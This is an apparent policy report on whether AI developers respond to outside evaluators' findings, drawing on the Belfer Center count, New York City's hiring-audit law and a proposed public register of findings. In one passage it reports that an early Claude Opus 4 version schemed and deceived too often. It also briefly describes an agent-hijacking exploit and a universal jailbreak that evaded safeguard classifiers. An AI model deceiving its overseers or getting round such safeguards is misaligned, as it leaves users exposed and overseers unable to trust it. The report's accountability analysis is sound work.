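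For many small deployers, the cheapest protection is to give the chatbot less to do. It can answer general questions without access to accounts, or draft replies for an employee to approve. Twelve of the 17 applications in Singapore's pilot had a person involved in this way. Approval helps only if the employee has time to read the drafts and knows enough to spot a mistake. A shop that can't test whether its chatbot handles refunds correctly, and can't afford many mistakes, should have the chatbot take the customer's details and let staff handle the refund.

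## Do companies act on what auditors and indices find?

A deployer that finds a fault in its own chatbot can fix it or switch the chatbot off. But when an outside evaluator finds a fault in the underlying model, usually only the developer can fix it, and few laws require it to. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Harvard's Belfer Center published on 18 November 2026, Stephen Casper and three colleagues tried to count how often developers respond to such findings. They saw no public sign of a specific response to most of the serious findings.

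### What the Belfer Center counted

Casper and colleagues collected 449 reports on frontier models that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, then narrowed the findings in steps.

| Step | Findings |
|---|---|
| All distinct findings in the reports | 1,120 |
| Adverse test results about an identifiable model or developer that may be a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks | 211 |
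| Those that also met the study's criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Of the 179, those with a specific, proportionate and public response from the company | 25 (14%) |
| Of the 179, those without one | 154 (86%) |

A response counted only if the company publicly described a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly attributed it to the outside finding. A general promise to take jailbreaks seriously would not count, nor would a real fix that the company announced without mentioning the finding. The response also had to be proportionate to the risk, which is a matter of judgement.

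The researchers also documented that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings in some way, but only one case involved binding action.

Using the developers' own frameworks to define a hazard strengthens the design, because a company can hardly dismiss a finding as irrelevant if its own framework treats that kind of danger as serious.

### Could silence hide a fix?

Companies may have acted on some of the 154 serious findings (86%) that have no public record of a response. A developer may fix a flaw quietly to avoid showing attackers where to look for similar ones. Its staff may also have found the flaw first and seen no reason to credit anyone else. If developers quietly fixed 65 of the 154, they acted on half of all the serious findings, and the public record doesn't rule that out.

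The count covers only published reports, so it may miss some of the findings that were handled best. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reproduces parts of the company's contracts with outside assessors. Under these contracts, the assessor's work and any output from an unreleased model are confidential, and the assessor needs written approval to publish. If an assessor finds a flaw before release and OpenAI fixes it, the public may never hear about the flaw or the fix.

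A case unrelated to AI shows that a missing response can be misleading. The New York City Comptroller once made three recommendations to the commission that audits city agencies' employment practices. The commission disagreed with two and didn't respond to the third. A follow-up audit found that the commission had carried out all three.

Developers also had little time to act on some of the reports, which were only about three months old when the study appeared. And when a flawed model has downloadable weights, its developer can't change the copies people already have.

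On the other hand, the 25 documented responses may overstate what evaluators achieved. They are based on the companies' own descriptions, and a fix that sounds specific may not work. A company might also credit an evaluator for a change it was going to make anyway. Casper has argued publicly for more audits as a co-author of the proposal by Brundage and colleagues, so it would be useful for a less committed team to recode a sample of the findings.

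The study is much stronger evidence about what outsiders can verify than about what developers do. A bank that reads about a serious flaw in its chatbot's model will usually find no public statement that the developer has fixed it, so the bank will have to ask the developer or try the attack itself.

### Changes that followed outside tests

Developers sometimes respond thoroughly. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* describes two cases that the companies disclosed in September 2025. In the first, the American institute, CAISI, found two new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's systems. OpenAI's engineers had thought them useless to an attacker because of other safeguards. The government researchers combined them with a known method of hijacking AI agents and took over another user's agent in about half of their attempts. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws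 within one business day of hearing about them.

In the second case, government testers found a universal jailbreak, a technique that works for many kinds of harmful request. Anthropic's standard detection tools missed it. Anthropic decided a patch wouldn't be enough and restructured its whole safeguard architecture. The testers had access to Claude at several stages of development and to the classifiers that guard it, and Anthropic said deeper access could help testers find more sophisticated flaws.

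Outside testing has also affected which version of a model a company released. In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic disclosed that Apollo Research had advised against deploying an early version because it schemed and deceived too often. Anthropic released a later version and said it had largely fixed the problem, though readers had to rely mainly on Anthropic's own tests to judge that claim.

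A review can also lead a developer to change its test instead of its model. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download, it trained them to be as dangerous as possible to estimate what a criminal could do with them. It then asked outside assessors to criticise the method. OpenAI changed the final procedure in response, published which recommendations it had adopted, and gave reasons for rejecting the others. This probably wouldn't count as a mitigation in the Belfer study, but readers can check a published list of accepted and rejected recommendations, and very few developers have produced one.

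The two security flaws and the jailbreak were likely to get a response because the developer had invited the testers, each flaw was easy to demonstrate, and leaving it alone would have helped attackers. Developers may not respond as readily to a finding that a company has weak governance or is automating its research faster than it admits. Such a finding lacks the urgency of a working exploit, and a company that acts on it could lose its lead over competitors.

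### Whether a bad grade changes a company

Companies sometimes respond to indices by publishing more. The mean score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, for example, rose from 37 to 58 between the 2023 and 2024 editions. There is less evidence that companies change their behaviour. The Future of Life Institute makes recommendations to the companies it grades, yet of the eight companies in both its December 2025 and July 2026 editions, seven scored lower the second time and only Meta improved. Some of the declines were tiny, and experts' grades can shift for reasons unrelated to conduct, but if the index were changing companies' behaviour, more scores should have risen.

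*Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), an NPR segment on Iowa Public Radio, brought the July edition's finding about weakened commitments to a general audience. The next edition can show whether any of the companies restored a commitment after the publicity.

A company that disregards a finding often breaks no promise, because its safety framework leaves so much to its discretion. Stelling and colleagues found that such frameworks qualify major actions with phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate".

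### Buyers and insurers

Customers could put pressure on a developer by buying from someone else, but there is very little evidence on whether they do. Nobody seems to have published a study of whether models lose business after a bad grade, a good survey of how many buyers consult an index before they sign, or a well-documented case in which an audit stopped a purchase. Such cases may exist but have gone unreported, since companies rarely explain why they rejected a supplier.

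Buyers often have no published safety results to act on. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) describes a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which covered 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. Only 31 had a published safety result that readers could match to the specific model, and only nine had one by launch day. The companies may have run more tests in private, but a customer choosing a model on launch day would almost never have had a published result to compare.

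A researcher with usage data could test whether grades matter to customers by comparing models just above and just below a grade boundary. If they do, a model with 81 points and an A should gain more customers than one with 79 points and a B, by a larger margin than the two-point difference would explain. Frequent new releases would make the comparison noisy, so it would need many models.

Procurement rules are easier to study because they are written down, but they can require a document without requiring a good result. In December 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to request documents such as model or system cards from suppliers of language models. Developers write these documents themselves and can supply them even if their results are poor.

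Insurers have a better reason than most buyers to want accurate audits, because they lose money if a risky system passes. AIUC, the insurance start-up behind the quarterly agent tests mentioned earlier, publishes a standard for AI agents called AIUC-1 and links insurance cover to certification against it. If insurers charged less for agents that did well in audits, companies would save money by fixing the problems auditors found.

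But an insurer whose policy pays at most $10 million loses as much from a $10 million failure as from a $10 billion one, so it has little reason to pay for tests aimed at catastrophes. There seems to be no published data on whether certified agents cause fewer claims or get cheaper cover. Since January 2026, insurers have been able to use standard wording to exclude harm caused by generative AI from American general liability policies. An exclusion that applies to every model gives a customer no reason to choose a well-audited one.

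### New York City's hiring-audit law

The best evidence on whether compulsory, published audits change what deployers do comes from New York City. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor check the tools every year for racial and sex bias. Employers must post a summary of the audit on their websites and tell applicants about the tool. The law was meant to help applicants avoid unfair tools and give employers and vendors a reason to want fairer ones.

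The audits report an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, for a ratio of 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. But the city's law sets no minimum ratio. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out that the law doesn't require an employer to act on a disparity its audit reveals.

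In *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found audit reports from 18 (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%).

The other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers using the same software can therefore have different obligations, and each decides for itself whether the law applies. Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" for cases where outsiders can't tell whether a missing audit is a violation.

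Employers also had a financial reason not to publish their audits. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 a day, so a single violation that lasts all year costs at most $547,500. A discrimination lawsuit can cost much more, and a published audit might help the person suing. In the unique reports the students found, 96% of the impact ratios were above 0.8. Employers with bad results may have published less often, so these reports probably make hiring tools look fairer than they are.

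Even a published audit can miss a problem if applicants haven't stated their race or sex. Suppose that, in the earlier example, 20 more people applied without stating their sex and the tool rejected them all. If all 20 were women, the tool advanced 40 of 120 women, and the ratio is 0.67 instead of 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues found that many tools could violate the four-fifths rule once they allowed for missing data.

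The researchers searched for hundreds of hours over more than a year. By early November 2024 they had found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500, although more than 98% of Fortune 500 companies reportedly use software to track applicants. The city kept no central collection of the audits. Employers and auditors often posted a new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier results, and one report disappeared before the researchers had saved it properly.

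The city agency that enforces the law didn't make up for these weaknesses. The New York State Comptroller examined its work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called the enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the agency reviewed 32 companies' posted audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. It also reports that the city relied on complaints to find violations, but 75% of the comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline about AI hiring tools never reached the agency. A summary from the comptroller's office, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), adds that the agency struggled most when employers did not disclose that they used AI or did not post an audit.

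The agency agreed to carry out most of the comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. The law does not require employers to make a similar commitment when an audit finds bias. Wright and colleagues concluded that nobody could tell whether the law was reducing discrimination. This is a warning for laws on frontier models too, because a duty to publish achieves little if the company decides whether it is covered, nobody keeps the results, and the company does not have to respond to bad ones.

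### What happens to a finding in other industries

Casper and colleagues compare AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transportation and finance. They conclude that AI companies could respond more consistently to evaluators if there were formal mechanisms, like those in these industries, for access, response, remediation, verification and follow-up.

| Industry | What can follow a finding |
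|---|---|
| Food | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can order a recall if a company won't recall dangerous food itself |
| Drugs | A manufacturer normally has 15 working days to answer an inspector's observations if it wants the FDA to consider its reply before deciding on a warning letter |
| Nuclear energy | Federal inspectors are based at each operating plant, and the regulator can order a shutdown |
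| Transportation | The Department of Transportation must reply within 90 days to recommendations from federal accident investigators |
| Finance | The board that inspects accounting firms publishes its criticisms of a firm's quality controls if the firm doesn't resolve them within 12 months |

The accident investigators can't compel anyone to follow their recommendations, but they publish the status of each one, including whether they consider the response acceptable, and most are eventually adopted. Requiring companies to reply publicly may therefore achieve a good deal even without the power to punish them. The accounting rule is also promising for AI, because a firm can keep a weakness confidential only by fixing it.

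However, these industries also have tougher measures available. *Certified Safe* (2024) notes that the FDA and the aviation regulator can fine companies for noncompliance, and that companies must report failures to a central FDA registry. AI Now Institute's *What does the FDA do?* explains the advantage of putting the burden of proof on manufacturers before they sell anything, as drug law does. Enforcement that begins only after harm has occurred leaves the hardest work to under-resourced bodies, helps mainly people who can attract attention, and often comes too late. The Belfer study includes only one case of binding action on AI, which suggests that evaluators' findings rarely lead to even this kind of enforcement.

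### Turning a finding into a duty to respond

Independent evaluation still relies on the goodwill of a small group of companies, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). Before companies could have a duty to respond to findings, people would need somewhere to send them. *EvalCards* (2025) warns that a finding may not be investigated when the channels for reporting it are unclear. In *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the speaker says that some people who find a flaw in an AI model tell nobody, some email one company, and some rush to post it on social media first. Ordinary software has better systems for reporting flaws, and Google alone paid $12 million in one year to people who found them in its products.

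Such a channel should be open to people without a contract. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on flaw reporting, argues that independent researchers far outnumber invited ones and can react quickly to new problems, but tend to be overlooked in policy debates.

The developer should then have to answer in writing by a deadline. It could fix the problem, restrict access to the model, or explain why it will do neither. OpenAI's published answers about gpt-oss are a good example. Some findings have no fix, such as a discovery that a model is better at virology than expected, but the developer can still explain what it will do about the risk. The deadline should depend on the danger. A few days might be right for a flaw that lets attackers take over users' agents, and a few months for a weakness in governance.

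Someone other than the developer should then repeat the test. For a simple attack, this can take little effort. If the original attack worked half the time and the fix did nothing, five new attempts would all fail only about 3% of the time. The testers should also try variations, since a developer can easily block the exact wording in a report and leave the underlying weakness in place. For flaws too sensitive to publish, embedded evaluators could check the fix. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) argues for internal access that would often be enough to see whether an unannounced fix exists.

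Finally, a public register should list each serious finding with the affected model versions, the deadline, the developer's response and the result of the re-test. It could withhold the details of a dangerous flaw until the developer fixes it. Every entry should have a permanent address, so that a new result can't erase an old one as it did in New York. With such a register, Casper and colleagues could have looked up many of the responses they had to search for, and a bank could check for open findings before it renewed a contract.

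Judging by the Belfer numbers, developers could handle the load if the duty covered only serious findings, though they may object that weak or publicity-seeking reports would overwhelm them. The 179 significant-risk findings appeared over three and a half years, or about one a week for the whole industry. That rate will probably rise as evaluators use AI to search for flaws, but developers can also use AI to check and fix them.
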